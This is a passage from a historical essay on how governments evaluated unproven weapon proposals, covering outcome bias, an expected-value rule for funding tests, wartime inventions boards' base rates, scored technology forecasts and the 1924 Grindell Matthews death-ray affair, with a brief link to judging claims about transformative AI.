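# How states judged speculative weapon proposals before the technology worked

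## What a speculative weapon proposal was, and the two ways to misjudge one

A speculative weapon proposal is an offer or plan for a weapon that nobody has yet shown to work in service conditions. The Wright brothers made one when they wrote to their congressman on 18 January 1905 that they had flown 105 times in 1904 and could sell the government flying machines for scouting and carrying messages (Wright and Wright 1905). The US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification sent nobody to look and replied that the brothers had not yet brought their machine "to the stage of practical operation" (text from Dayton History Books, *The Wright Brothers*).

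From the 1790s to the 1940s, inventors, engineers and officers offered governments submarines, airships, death rays and long-range rockets. Officials had to say yes or no, often when the weapon existed only as a drawing or an unreliable prototype. Governments now face the same question with claims about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy, science or military power about as much as the industrial revolution did.

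Several kinds of body judged proposals. In Britain the Board of Admiralty set naval policy, and its head, the First Lord, usually sat in the cabinet. Until 1832 a separate Navy Board ran ship design and the dockyards. Sea officers disliked it, and Knight's *The Battle for Control of the Royal Navy 1801-1835* quotes an 1831 pamphleteer who accused its members of opposing every improvement they had not thought of themselves. War ministries judged proposals for armies, sometimes through a specialist body such as the ordnance board that answered the Wrights. Expensive questions went to the cabinet. In the early 1860s the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and his chancellor, William Gladstone, fought for six years over defence spending, mainly on the navy, as Lambert recounts in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*. In the world wars, inventions boards also sifted ideas from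 the public. The Royal Navy set one up in 1915 under Admiral Fisher, and according to The Engineer's *August 1915* the magazine's writers complained at the time that it had too few engineers.

### Four outcomes and two mistakes

Proposals can be sorted into four groups by what the state decided and what became of the idea. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) gives examples of two of these groups, both involving the French warship designer Dupuy de Lôme.

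- Funded and worked. In 1858 the French navy began building La Gloire, Dupuy de Lôme's armoured steam frigate. She did so well at sea in 1860 that the navy ordered ten more ironclads.
- Funded and failed. Before the Wrights wrote, the US War Department had already spent $50,000 on another inventor's powered aeroplane, which failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane*.
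- Refused and later worked. In 1845 Dupuy de Lôme had offered the French navy a smaller ironclad, with a belt of laminated iron about 6½ inches thick over the engines. The navy did not build it.
- Refused and never worked. Time's *Crackpot Holiday* describes a bomb full of skunk musk, which a member of the public sent to the US National Inventors Council. It was to sicken an enemy crew so badly that the Americans could board their ship, tow it home and fumigate it.

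The second and third outcomes look like blunders, but the result alone cannot show whether they were. A false acceptance happens when a state funds or buys a proposal that did not deserve it, judging by the evidence the state had when it decided or could have obtained then for a small sum. A false rejection happens when a state refuses a proposal that, by the same standard, deserved a test or funding.

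The French navy's refusal of Dupuy de Lôme's ironclad in 1845 is a good test case. By then, Breemer writes, gunfire tests on both sides of the Channel had persuaded naval men that iron plate stopped shot no better than oak and threw worse splinters when it broke. The French navy had been running its own tests on iron-faced timber since 1833. In October 1855, three French floating batteries with four inches of wrought iron took repeated hits from a Russian fort at Kinburn, on the Black Sea, with no appreciable damage. The navy changed its decision after the evidence changed, which is roughly what one would want. If there is a case against the refusal, it is that the navy could have got more evidence cheaply, since it had a firing range and could have tested a sample of Dupuy de Lôme's own plate for the price of the iron. The American reply to the Wright brothers in 1905 is harder to defend,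 because an officer could have taken a train to Dayton and questioned people who had watched the flights.

### Why the foolish admirals survive

People find it hard to judge a decision this way, even when they agree that they should. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Both versions gave them the same odds.

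The original study of the heart case had only twenty students, each of whom saw both versions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect. Ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Hindsight bias, a related error, makes this worse, because people who know how something ended overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

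Baron and Hershey allow two uses of outcomes as evidence. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may take a bad result as a hint of a bad decision, and historians are often in that position because a committee's papers are missing. A judge can also learn the odds from a long run of similar decisions, as one can learn the make-up of an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards from it. Neither use justifies judging a single well-documented refusal by its outcome.

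Mistaken refusals are better known than correct ones. A rejected weapon that later works makes its inventor famous, and a biographer prints the letter of refusal, while ideas such as the skunk bomb get no such attention. The National Inventors Council had looked at 29,300 proposals when Time described it. According to the Naval Submarine League, inventors also swamped Congress and the War and Navy Departments during the American Civil War. The Board of Ordnance and Fortification had stock paragraphs for inventors of perpetual motion machines. Most of these refusals were surely right, if only because most inventions fail, as the historian David Edgerton told strategy+business. But being right so often is little evidence of good judgment. If one proposal in a thousand is workable, a clerk who rejects them all unread will be right 99.9% of the time.

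Some of the famous stories are also untrue. Many books and websites, including Weapons and Warfare, repeat as fact a remark from 1828 in which Lord Melville's Admiralty declares it a "bounden duty" to discourage steam vessels. The naval historian N. A. M. Rodger concluded that it "was never said" and that Melville took the opposite view in his minute on the supposed occasion. The naval constructor D. K. Brown quoted that finding in *Correspondence*, a 1980 letter to the Journal of Naval Engineering, and added that Melville's administration had a creditable record of ordering steamships. Hore (2000), in *Lord Melville, the Admiralty and the Coming of Steam Navigation*, likewise concluded that the Admiralty embraced the new technology. Knight attributes part of the Admiralty's bad reputation to writers' continued reliance on one hostile memoir, left by the Admiralty clerk Sir John Briggs and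 published in 1897.

In McCaffrie's version, given in *Submarines South East Asia*, Admiral Sir Arthur Wilson called the submarine "underhand, unfair and damned unEnglish" in 1902. The Royal Navy had already ordered five submarines in 1900, according to The Spectator (1901), though the order is much less well known than the remark.

### When a test is worth its price

Baron and Hershey quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, for whom a decision is a bet and its quality "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". For a weapon test this gives a simple rule. Let C be the cost of the test, V the value to the state if the weapon works, and p the probability that it does. The state should pay for the test when

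p × V > C.

Suppose a hypothetical weapon costs £1,000 to test, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and would be worth £50 million if it worked. The expected gain is £50 million divided by 10,000, or £5,000, which is five times the cost of the test. A sensible board would pay for the test, knowing that it would almost certainly lose its £1,000. The break-even probability is the cost of the test divided by the value of a working weapon, here 1 in 50,000.

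If the board tested 10,000 proposals of this sort, it would spend £10 million and could expect one success, worth £50 million. There is about a 37% chance that all 10,000 would fail. The board would then face questions about spending £10 million on cranks, even though it had decided correctly every time. Officials who can foresee those questions have a reason to refuse tests that the rule recommends.

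The rule requires a probability that nobody can determine from a letter. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected gain drops to £500 and the board should keep its money. Experience with similar claims can narrow the range of plausible probabilities somewhat.

The other input is worse, because it usually comes from the person asking for money. Suppose the inventor of the £50 million weapon writes again to say that, on reflection, it would win any war in a week and is worth £5 billion. The rule now approves the same £1,000 test at odds of 1 in 5 million. The inventor has supplied no new fact about whether the machine works. The rival argument, the claim that a state must act because another country will otherwise get the weapon first, can have the same effect. It raises the cost of being wrong and leaves the probability where it was. (If the rival is known to be spending heavily, that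 is some evidence that its experts believe in the weapon. The bare possibility of a rival is no evidence at all.)

A board can protect itself by working out V itself, from what its forces would do with the weapon, and by lowering p as the claims grow, since a bigger claim has more ways to be false. Neither estimate is very exact. A low C is probably better protection. When a decisive trial takes a day of an officer's time, the board can ignore the inventor's figure for V and run the trial.

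### Letting someone else go first

Besides testing or refusing a proposal, a state could adopt a wait-and-buy policy, letting others pay for the early development and its failures, then buying or copying whatever worked. Breemer gives Whitehall's rule as "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate". Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship design as Surveyor of the Navy, explained the reasoning when the French began their ironclads. He argued that Britain, "possessing as she does so large a navy", had no interest in introducing costly new ships that would make its own obsolete, but had to follow at once if a foreign power did so.

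The expected loss from waiting is mostly the chance of a war before the state catches up, multiplied by the harm of fighting it without the weapon. With an invented 2% chance of war each year, a two-year lag carries a risk of about 4% and a ten-year lag about 18%. The option to wait also changes the rule for a test. If the state could have the weapon a little later anyway, V is only the value of having it sooner. If that is £5 million instead of the £50 million in the example above, the expected gain is £500 and the £1,000 test is no longer worth buying. So a refusal under a sound wait-and-buy policy is not a false rejection, even when the weapon turns out to work.

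Britain caught up quickly on ironclads. The French ordered their first three in March 1858. The Admiralty ordered HMS Warrior in May 1859 and commissioned her in the summer of 1861, about a year after the trials of the French La Gloire. Warrior had an iron hull and nearly twice La Gloire's displacement. Lambert argues that Britain let France lead on purpose, because British industry could out-build the French whenever it had to, and notes that the Admiralty had a design for an ironclad frigate ready by March 1858. Breemer describes a less calm reaction, in which the head of the Admiralty was "mortified and vexed" and Walker had to take back his doubts about the French ships. Both accounts may be right, since a finished design and idle capacity shorten the lag even when ministers are alarmed.

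Britain took longer to catch up in other cases. France laid down the first armoured warship to make extensive use of steel in 1872, and British yards followed seven years later, partly because British steel was uneven in quality. In 1874 the navy's chief constructor visited the Creusot works in France to study its methods. The Royal Navy also adopted breech-loading guns in the early 1860s, gave them up in 1865 after a series of accidents, and launched its first ship with breech-loaders in open armoured mounts in 1887, ten years after the French. Britain escaped the consequences of both delays because Prussia had defeated France in 1870 and Britain did not have to fight a first-rate navy. By the standard this report applies to other states, that luck does not make the delays reasonable risks.

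A policy of waiting also depends on being able to see what others are doing. On 6 April 1900 the First Lord, George Goschen, told the Commons that the submarine was essentially a weapon for naval powers on the defensive (Hansard 1900). On 3 May he said that the Admiralty had made no experiments of its own but was keeping "the most careful and consecutive watch" on foreign ones (Hansard 1900). Goschen then ordered British boats, as the Admiralty's spokesman later confirmed (Hansard 1901). Sellers argued that waiting was dangerous. The Wrights told a British officer in January 1905 that a government with their flying machine and instruction might gain several years on governments that held out for a perfected one.

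### What the judges had to go on

Scoring a decision by what the state knew that day means asking what sort of evidence it had. Seven sorts turn up again and again between the 1790s and the 1940s, and they differ a great deal in price:

- an inventor's word, which was nearly all that stood behind the death rays of 1913 to 1940;
- a calculation from known physics, as with radar in 1935 and the uranium bomb in 1940;
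- the opinion of an expert committee, on which the German and British governments relied for airships;
- trials of a prototype, the usual evidence for submarines;
- a performance contract, under which the state pays only if a machine meets stated figures in an official trial, as the US Army eventually arranged with the Wrights;
- the state's own experiments, such as the German and American work on rockets;
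- secret reports about a rival's weapon, which were what Britain had on the German rocket in 1943 and 1944.

Before reading a proposal, a judge could also ask what share of similar proposals had ever succeeded. That share is the base rate and the natural starting point for estimating p.

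## How often such claims came true: wartime inventions boards and scored forecasts

Estimating a base rate requires a large set of proposals that someone counted. During the world wars, governments asked the public for ideas, and a few of the offices that read the letters recorded totals. The largest total is American. In July 1915, two months after a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, US Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Thomas Edison to head a board of civilian inventors and engineers. Eleven engineering and scientific societies picked most of the members, and the Naval Consulting Board first met that October. Scott (1920), who had been the army's liaison officer to the board, wrote its official history, *Naval Consulting Board of the United States*.

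Some members of the Naval Consulting Board had interests of their own. The Edison Papers traces the idea for the board to Edison's chief engineer, Miller Reese Hutchison, who sat on it while trying to sell Edison batteries for the navy's submarines. He earned a commission on each battery.

### From 110,000 letters to one machine

The board's secretary, Thomas Robins, at first handled the public's letters with his own office staff. After the United States entered the war on 6 April 1917, the letters multiplied, and by June the board had eight examiners. On its busiest day that year the office dealt with some 600 letters. Junior examiners read everything and passed on anything that seemed to have the slightest merit. Senior examiners sent the best of these ideas to the chairman of one of the board's technical committees, who collected written comments from every member and drew up a report.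 If the idea needed money, the full board voted and the Navy Secretary had to approve the grant. A committee member then ran the experiment, and a favourable report went to the naval bureau concerned.

Scott estimates that about 110 of the roughly 110,000 proposals that reached the board and the Navy Department went to committees. The navy put one into production, the Ruggles orientator, a pilot's seat hung in gimbals so that an instructor could tip, roll and spin a trainee on the ground. Because this was a training device, the navy got no weapon from the proposals, although Scott adds that the board developed several other devices that might have seen use later. The orientator's route to production was also unusual. W. Guy Ruggles had failed to interest many other people before he approached the board in January 1918, and the board made Robins a committee of one with power to develop the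 machine.

The figure of 110 was probably calculated from an estimate. Scott admits that no statistics exist for referrals to committees, but estimates that not more than one proposal in a thousand deserved one, and one thousandth of 110,000 is 110. Scott also reports, as something "understood", that the US Army's inventions section received 25,000 ideas of which 25 had value, which is again exactly one in a thousand. These two figures support at most the claim that the people who read the proposals thought about one in a thousand worthwhile.

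The total of 110,000 is firmer. The National Park Service's *Thomas Edison and Military Preparedness* gives "approximately 11,000" suggestions, with the same 110 referrals and the same single success, which would make the referral rate one in a hundred. That figure is almost certainly missing a zero. Scott prints a subject index covering some 30,000 of the proposals, more than 9,400 of them for protecting ships, and an office that could receive 600 letters in a day would have reached 11,000 in under three weeks at that rate.

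Scott also breaks the proposals down by quality, using samples of unstated size. Three quarters were amateurish attempts by people who had not experimented and knew only part of the facts. Another 16% were old or no better than existing devices, and 7% were impracticable. Of the remaining 2%, half belonged with the army and half came from inventors who were still working on their ideas. About 14% of the writers seemed to have tried anything out, and about 1% seemed to be insane. If the samples were representative, about 1,100 inventors were still working on their ideas, ten times the number of proposals that reached a committee. Scott does not report what became of them.

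Most letter writers named a goal that everybody already shared and left out the means. They proposed magnets that would have had to work at impossible distances, and nets and plates to stop torpedoes, without working out how much these would slow a ship or impair its steering. The letters followed the news. After a well-publicised sinking, the examiners would predict more proposals for nets and plates, which arrived within a few days.

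At first the board told inventors why it had refused them. Many wrote back to argue, and the examiners concluded that no letter could convince an inventor that a device was worthless. The board then stopped giving reasons, much as the US Army had resorted to a stock reply to flying-machine inventors. This saved time, but an inventor whose good idea had one fixable fault would not learn what the fault was. Examiners did explain the problem to people who visited the New York office, many of whom laughed and left.

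As a rule, the board asked anyone who claimed to have beaten a law of physics for a working model. None of the perpetual-motion inventors produced one. The board once sent a man 90 miles to look at a flywheel that was supposed to save 15% of the energy put into it. After a slight push, the wheel stopped about five degrees short of a full turn, and its inventor wanted someone else to make up the difference.

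### Other boards and other definitions

The table lists the American figures alongside those of the other boards. The last row comes from Time and the others from Scott.

| Body | Received | Kept after sifting | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Naval Consulting Board and Navy Department | about 110,000 | about 110 | 1 put into production |
| US Army inventions section | 25,000 | no figure | 25 "of value" |
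| French inventions commission, August 1914 to November 1918 | 44,976 | 1,958 (4.3%) | no figure |
| French inventions administration, from November 1915 (part of the same pile) | 35,313 | 1,654 | 781 (2.2%) |
| British Board of Invention and Research, to July 1918 | about 53,000 | no figure | no figure |
| US National Inventors Council, from August 1940 into 1941 | 29,300 | no figure | secret |

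The French commission retained proposals at about forty times the American rate, partly because "retained" in France meant that the commission thought a proposal worth keeping for study. The 781 in the next row are proposals that officers had worked out in detail and passed to the technical bureaus as fit for immediate application. These had not yet reached production, so the 781 can't be compared with the American production figure.

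Scott also thought French proposals were better because France had long kept a large army and its own arms factories. The French had facilities for study and experiment too, which impressed him more than anything else about their system. The Naval Consulting Board had no laboratory and relied on commercial firms and on members who owned workshops. In the rule p × V > C, a laboratory lowers C, the cost of a test, so it makes sense to keep ideas with a smaller p. This may partly explain why the French retained more proposals.

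The British figures are less useful for estimating the base rate, because Scott had no figure for how many ideas the government adopted. Fisher's inventions board, properly the Board of Invention and Research, had Rutherford and other Fellows of the Royal Society among its advisers, according to The National Archives' *Admiralty*. Of the 53,000 proposals in Scott's count, 36,000 concerned submarines, mines and naval engineering, 13,000 ordnance and about 4,000 aircraft. Totals as low as 41,000 also circulate for Britain, and an earlier closing date or a different way of counting repeats could explain the difference. In April 1918 an MP asked how many inventors had received rewards, but the Admiralty's spokesman could not say and doubted whether it would be expedient to say (Hansard (1918)). A separate Munitions Inventions Department, discussed below in the story of a tank, sifted ideas for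 land warfare.

A count of zero can be equally uninformative. Winston Churchill, then First Lord, told the Commons in May 1914 that the Admiralty had closely examined a very large number of plans for saving submarine crews and had judged none "worthy of a trial" (Hansard (1914)). Some of the inventors had offered to demonstrate their devices at the Admiralty's expense. The Admiralty had tried none of them, so the zero reflects its opinion and is weak evidence about the devices.

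Time reported that the US Army and Navy had accepted some of the inventions sent to the National Inventors Council, which then became military secrets. The magazine could describe the trained seals and the sneezing-powder shell because they were not secret, so its readers saw a sample that left out the accepted inventions.

### What an examiner can do at one in a thousand

Suppose that 110 of the 110,000 American proposals really were good, and give them to an imaginary examiner who passes 90% of the good ones and only 1% of the bad ones. That is a very able examiner. The results are:

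- good proposals passed: 90% of 110 = 99
- bad proposals passed: 1% of 109,890 = about 1,099
- share of passed proposals that are good: 99 ÷ 1,198 = about 8%

Bad proposals outnumber good ones by 999 to 1 at the start. A favourable verdict is 90 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, so it improves the odds that a proposal is good to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. Only about 8% of this examiner's recommendations would therefore be good. That will seem absurdly low to anyone who has met the examiner and heard the reasoning, which is why the calculation is worth doing.

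The calculation also explains why the board used several stages. If a second reader of equal skill reviews the 1,198 survivors, about 89 good proposals and 11 bad ones remain, so 89% of what is left is good. The two rounds together reject 21 of the 110 good proposals. The second review helps only if the two readers make different mistakes. If the second reader went to the same college, reads the first one's notes and passes exactly the same proposals, the share of good ones stays at 8%.

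Raising the share of good proposals helps as much as improving the examiner. If 2.2% of proposals were good, which is the share the French sent on as ready for use, about two in three of the proposals approved by the same examiner working alone would be good.

The real American examiners were much stricter than the imaginary one. They referred 110 proposals, about one in a thousand, so they passed at most about 0.1% of the bad ones. The figures don't show what share of the good proposals they rejected, because the board could have referred 110 whether it had received 110 good ones or 2,000.

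Scott gives a reason to worry about that second rate. Everyone who did this work, both naval officers and civilians, soon got into "a negative frame of mind" about inventions. Scott could not decide whether the cause was ordinary conservatism or the quality of the mail. The suggested remedy was to have one group grade the proposals, without ruling on their use, and send the best to readers who still expected to find something. For ideas from within the navy, Scott wanted to replace names with numbers so that examiners could not tell an admiral's suggestion from a sailor's. Both measures seem sensible and inexpensive.

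### From reading letters to setting problems

The British and American boards both came to expect more from research they directed than from ideas the public mailed in. Britain's Board of Invention and Research soon ranked scientific inquiry into definite naval problems first, research in promising directions second, and the public's schemes last. In January 1918 the Admiralty added a department of experiment and research to work on problems that arose at sea, and at the end of that year it merged the department with the board. In the United States, the National Research Council, a body of scientists with army money and attachés in London and Paris, grew up alongside the Naval Consulting Board and took over much of the technical work, leaving the board mainly to read letters.

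Lack of information was the main cause. Useful inventors, in Scott's account, knew the current state of the device they were trying to improve, the difficulties with it and the result the navy wanted, while the public knew only what censored newspapers printed. Teams at Nahant and New London, on the New England coast, developed submarine listening devices by working on them together. One researcher, William Coolidge, was experimenting with underwater listening tubes whose metal parts were joined by a rubber coupling. When the coupling came apart, he heard better without the metal and concluded that rubber was better for picking up sound in water, a discovery that depended on having the equipment to work with.

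The board tried to inform the public with a bulletin on submarines in July 1917 and two more in 1918, on submarines and on aeroplanes. Afterwards, fewer worthless letters came in and the average quality rose slightly. Scientific American published a less patient article, "Ideas That Will Not Work", in September 1917, according to its later piece *Desperately Seeking Anti-Submarine Weapons, 1915*. Informing the public fully would have revealed the limits of the navy's equipment to thousands of strangers and to the enemy.

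This is a good argument for directed research, but the record does not allow a fair comparison. The research teams had money, ships and secret data, while a letter got a few minutes of a tired examiner's attention. Scott was also writing the official history of men whose own inventions take up two of its chapters. The evidence is strong that unaided letters yielded very little, but weaker on what outsiders might have done with a tenth of the laboratory budget.

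### Refusals that nobody reopened

None of these boards appears to have gone back to its refusals to see how many had been mistakes, so every figure for "good" proposals counts proposals that the judges liked. A board could have checked at little expense by drawing refused letters at random and giving them to fresh readers with time and a workshop. If 300 refusals contained nothing good, the board could have been about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of all its refusals were good. For 110,000 proposals, that still allows up to 1,100 missed ones. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the scale that matters here, the readers would have had to find nothing good in about 3,000 letters.

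Two anecdotes are good enough to examine in place of a check. The first concerns the depth charge, a bomb that explodes at a chosen depth when water pressure works a valve. Admiral Sir Percy Scott complained in a memoir, quoted in the online discussion *Earlier Depth Charges*, that Captain P. H. Colomb submitted such a design on 1 October 1914 and Admiral Sir Charles Madden submitted a similar one on 19 October, with a howitzer to throw the charges. Scott headed the Admiralty's anti-submarine department but heard of neither design. The navy was losing ships to submarines at the time and had little to hit them with once they dived. According to Scientific American's *Tackling the Submarine, 1916*, a depth charge first sank a submarine in March 1916.

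The Admiralty had not turned the idea down, although Percy Scott's account makes it sound like a false rejection. The military writer Brad Reynolds reports that its Submarine Attack Committee had ordered a "droppable mine" in 1913, before a suitable valve existed, and that the engineer Herbert Taylor supplied the valve in 1914. Kirkby (2019) adds that in October 1914 Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the main British fleet, asked for a "mine" set off by water pressure to be developed immediately. So several people in the navy wanted the same weapon in the same month. The failure Scott described was in filing, and it may have delayed the weapon. The length of any delay is hard to judge, because a working valve still had to be made into a safe weapon that a small ship could carry and drop without damaging its own stern.

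The second case reflects worse on the officials. In 1912 Lancelot de Mole, an Australian draughtsman who had worked on heavy haulage in rough country, sent the British War Office sketches for an armoured vehicle running on a chain track. In 1913 the War Office returned some of them, saying it was no longer experimenting with chain rails. Wright (2008), in *The Design Was Not Passed On*, describes what followed. De Mole submitted the design again in 1915 or early 1916, this time to the Munitions Inventions Department, which asked for a working model and did not tell the committee then developing the tank. An inventions board in South Australia objected that the machine might fall into a hole. De Mole then joined the army, had a one-eighth scale model built with a friend's money, and carried it to England. A first committee approved it in January 1918. De Mole then fell ill, and when he returned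 in March he found the model in a basement and learned that the committee's letter of recommendation had not been forwarded.

In 1919 a royal commission on rewards for inventors credited de Mole with a brilliant design that anticipated the tank of 1916 and in some respects surpassed it. *A Pre-War Tank* (Otago Witness, 1920) reported that counsel for the Crown conceded it would have made a better machine than the tank used on the Somme. The commission gave de Mole no award because he could not show that the government had used his idea. The Ministry of Munitions later paid £987 for expenses (Hansard, *War Invention Claims (Mr. de Mole)*). The Spectator (1919) called the loss "an incalculable misfortune" and asked why the War Office had kept no record.

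That verdict deserves somewhat less weight because the commissioners already knew that tanks worked, and Baron and Hershey's students judged decisions differently when they knew the outcome. De Mole's design left the engine and guns to specialists, and nobody has ever built it at full size. In 1912 the War Office also had no trenches to cross, so V was small. Its refusal at the time was defensible, though a cheap model might have been worth asking for.

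The later handling of de Mole's proposal is much harder to defend. By the time he wrote again, V was enormous, and a committee existed to build exactly this kind of vehicle. A messenger could have walked across London to consult it, though Wright suggests that secrecy may have kept the inventions office from knowing about it. Judged by the evidence the state could easily have obtained, this looks like a false rejection. How much Britain lost is less certain, because a British prototype was running by September 1915. The likely gains from de Mole's machine were better steering and the ability to climb out backwards.

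Two cases among a couple of hundred thousand proposals are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest looking at how ideas were passed on. In both, the idea failed to reach the people working on the problem, and a sharper initial examiner would not have changed that.

### Forecasts with dates attached

Forecasters of military technology date their published claims, so the claims can be scored later. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. They took 81 statements about land warfare from five sources, including a magazine article, a Brookings book by Michael O'Hanlon and a thriller by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements they felt competent to judge, usually 0 or 1, with partial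 credit for statements that were partly true. A forecast scored 1 if, by 2020, anyone in any advanced country had a finished system that had passed its tests, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally.

The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) had found a similar split in 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication came true, compared with half or fewer in every other field, including defence. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the cost and power of computing that were already under way in 1967. Kott used figures like these in *When the world's at stake* (War on the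 Rocks) to argue that such forecasts are right 70–80% of the time and that decisions about military technology should rely on them.

Carie Mullins and colleagues at the Tauri Group, a consultancy later called Bryce, found much lower success rates. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), their 2012 study for the Pentagon collected 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and trend methods were best at predicting when. Kott and Perconti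 report that 38–39% of the forecasts in that paper succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% of longer ones did. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered only forecasts looking ten or more years ahead and included subjects such as population and the economy. Among these, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded (47 of 128).

Much of the gap between 76% and 37% comes from how the forecasts were scored. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. Suppose a forecast made in 1990 said a weapon would exist by 2020. If the weapon appeared in 2000, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, while Mullins would fail it for missing the window from 2011 to 2029. If it appeared in 2025, Mullins would pass the forecast and Kott and Perconti would fail it. Kott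 and Perconti's rule is more useful to a ministry deciding whether to worry about a weapon at all, and Mullins's is more useful to one timing a purchase.

The comparison between methods in the 2018 study is less reliable. Excluding one method with only eight forecasts, expert opinion did worst, with 10 successes out of 61. But nearly all of those forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the report was at fault. Similarly, half of the successes for trend analysis came from one NASA report.

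Vague wording makes forecasts hard to score in all of these studies. Kott and Perconti left out statements such as "growing role of information" and deleted qualifiers, so "possible, if sufficient progress is made" became "will be available". As a result, a forecaster who thought a weapon had one chance in three is scored the same as one who was certain. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and some of those needed considerable interpretation. The RAND report predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942, and the researchers assumed they were misreading it.

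Some forecasts in Kott and Perconti's list also contradict each other. O'Hanlon forecast that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, while two other authors forecast aircraft with lasers that could shoot down other aircraft. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. At least one forecast in each pair had to be wrong, which helps explain why their category scored only 0.50.

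Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the 2018 study, made a more basic complaint in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, concluding that very little can be learned from that study or its predecessors. Hardly any of the forecasters stated a probability, most had no strong reason to be accurate, and nobody knows how hard the questions were. Easy questions produce high scores, so without a simple method for comparison, such as extending past trends in a straight line, a score of 76% could reflect either insight or caution. Open Philanthropy puts more trust in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's project, in which experts chose between fixed answers, so the chance of guessing correctly at random was known. Some of its questions had a 25-year horizon, including whether a given state would deploy a nuclear weapon, and Tetlock and colleagues published further long-range results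 in 2023.

Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that arrived by 2020 without anyone on their list having forecast them, a gap they consider more profound. The inventions boards left the same gap when they filed their refusals and did not follow up.

A forecasting record of 76% does not conflict with an inventor's record of one in a thousand, because a forecaster predicts that someone, somewhere, will build a kind of machine by a certain year, while an inventor claims that their own design will work. Anyone who predicted in 1900 that armies would fly aeroplanes by 1920 was right, but nearly every letter about flying machines in the war ministries' files in 1900 was worthless. An official could consistently believe the forecast and refuse the letters, provided that someone was also looking for the one or two inventors who had actually flown.

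## An inventor's word without a controlled test: death rays, 1913 to 1940

Most of the letters in the inventions boards' files described machines their writers had never built, but inventors of death rays usually had something to show. A death ray was a beam, supposedly electrical, that would kill soldiers, set off explosives or stop engines at a distance. Governments wanted one mainly as a defence against bombers. Aircraft engines took their spark from a magneto, a small generator, so a beam that disrupted magnetos would bring aeroplanes down.

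The idea of a death ray was circulating before the First World War. Airminded's *An early death ray* recounts how, in June 1913, C. G. Grey of the Aeroplane mocked a rumour that an inventor had won over the British war secretary with a wireless device that would stop every aircraft engine within seven miles. Grey suggested that friendly pilots carry a clockwork drive. In Airminded's *The death ray men*, the historian Brett Holman lists 25 people who claimed to have such a ray before 1939, though the list is incomplete and may contain duplicates. He found no credible evidence that any of these rays got beyond a prototype. An official in 1924 had to deal with the claimants one at a time, without knowing how later claims would turn out.

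### Harry Grindell Matthews and the Air Ministry

Harry Grindell Matthews, an English electrical engineer, had dealt with the services before. Around 1912 he offered them a radio telephone for aircraft and asked that no experts attend the demonstration. He called it off when, by his account, observers began taking the apparatus apart. During the First World War he steered a boat by remote control across a pond in Richmond Park for the Admiralty. An MP later said in Parliament that the Admiralty had paid £25,000 for the invention, which the navy never used. Matthews gave reporters the same figure in an interview in *Ray of Death*, a 1924 newspaper report held in New Zealand's online archive Papers Past. He added that British experts had first rejected the device and that Britain changed its mind only after the French had let him demonstrate it.

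In the spring of 1924 Matthews showed journalists a ray, and a reporter from Autocar described the demonstration in the issue of 18 April. The room, the bench and the small petrol engine used in the demonstration all belonged to Matthews. At his invitation, the visitors inspected the engine to check that the magneto led only to the sparking plug. Matthews switched on about a kilowatt from at least 45 feet away, and the engine stopped firing. It picked up again when he switched off. The reporter heard that a shield of thick glass or metal made no difference, and wondered whether there could be any future war.

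In February the Air Ministry asked Matthews for a demonstration, and it repeated the invitation several times, according to its official statement, reprinted in Papers Past's *The "Death Ray"*. Matthews arranged nothing until late May. By then the newspapers were campaigning for him, and on 22 May three MPs put down questions (Hansard, 1924). One said that a French syndicate had formed to acquire the patent and asked the government to keep it in British hands. William Leach, the Under-Secretary of State for Air, replied that the ministry was in touch with the inventor and that it would be inadvisable to make a full statement yet.

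Matthews met Air Vice-Marshal Sir Geoffrey Salmond on Saturday 24 May, and on Monday he received representatives of the air force, navy and army in his laboratory. He lit an electric lamp and stopped a small motorcycle engine from about 15 yards, with apparatus he had supplied and set up himself. Major H. E. Wimperis, the ministry's acting director of scientific research, stood in the path of the ray. Leach later told the House of Commons, to laughter, that Wimperis was doing well, according to the Hauraki Plains Gazette's *The "Death Ray"* (1924).

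The officials concluded that they could form no definite opinion under those conditions, and made an immediate offer:

- The government would supply an ordinary small petrol engine.
- Matthews would stop it with his ray, and would not have to disclose what the ray was or how he produced it.
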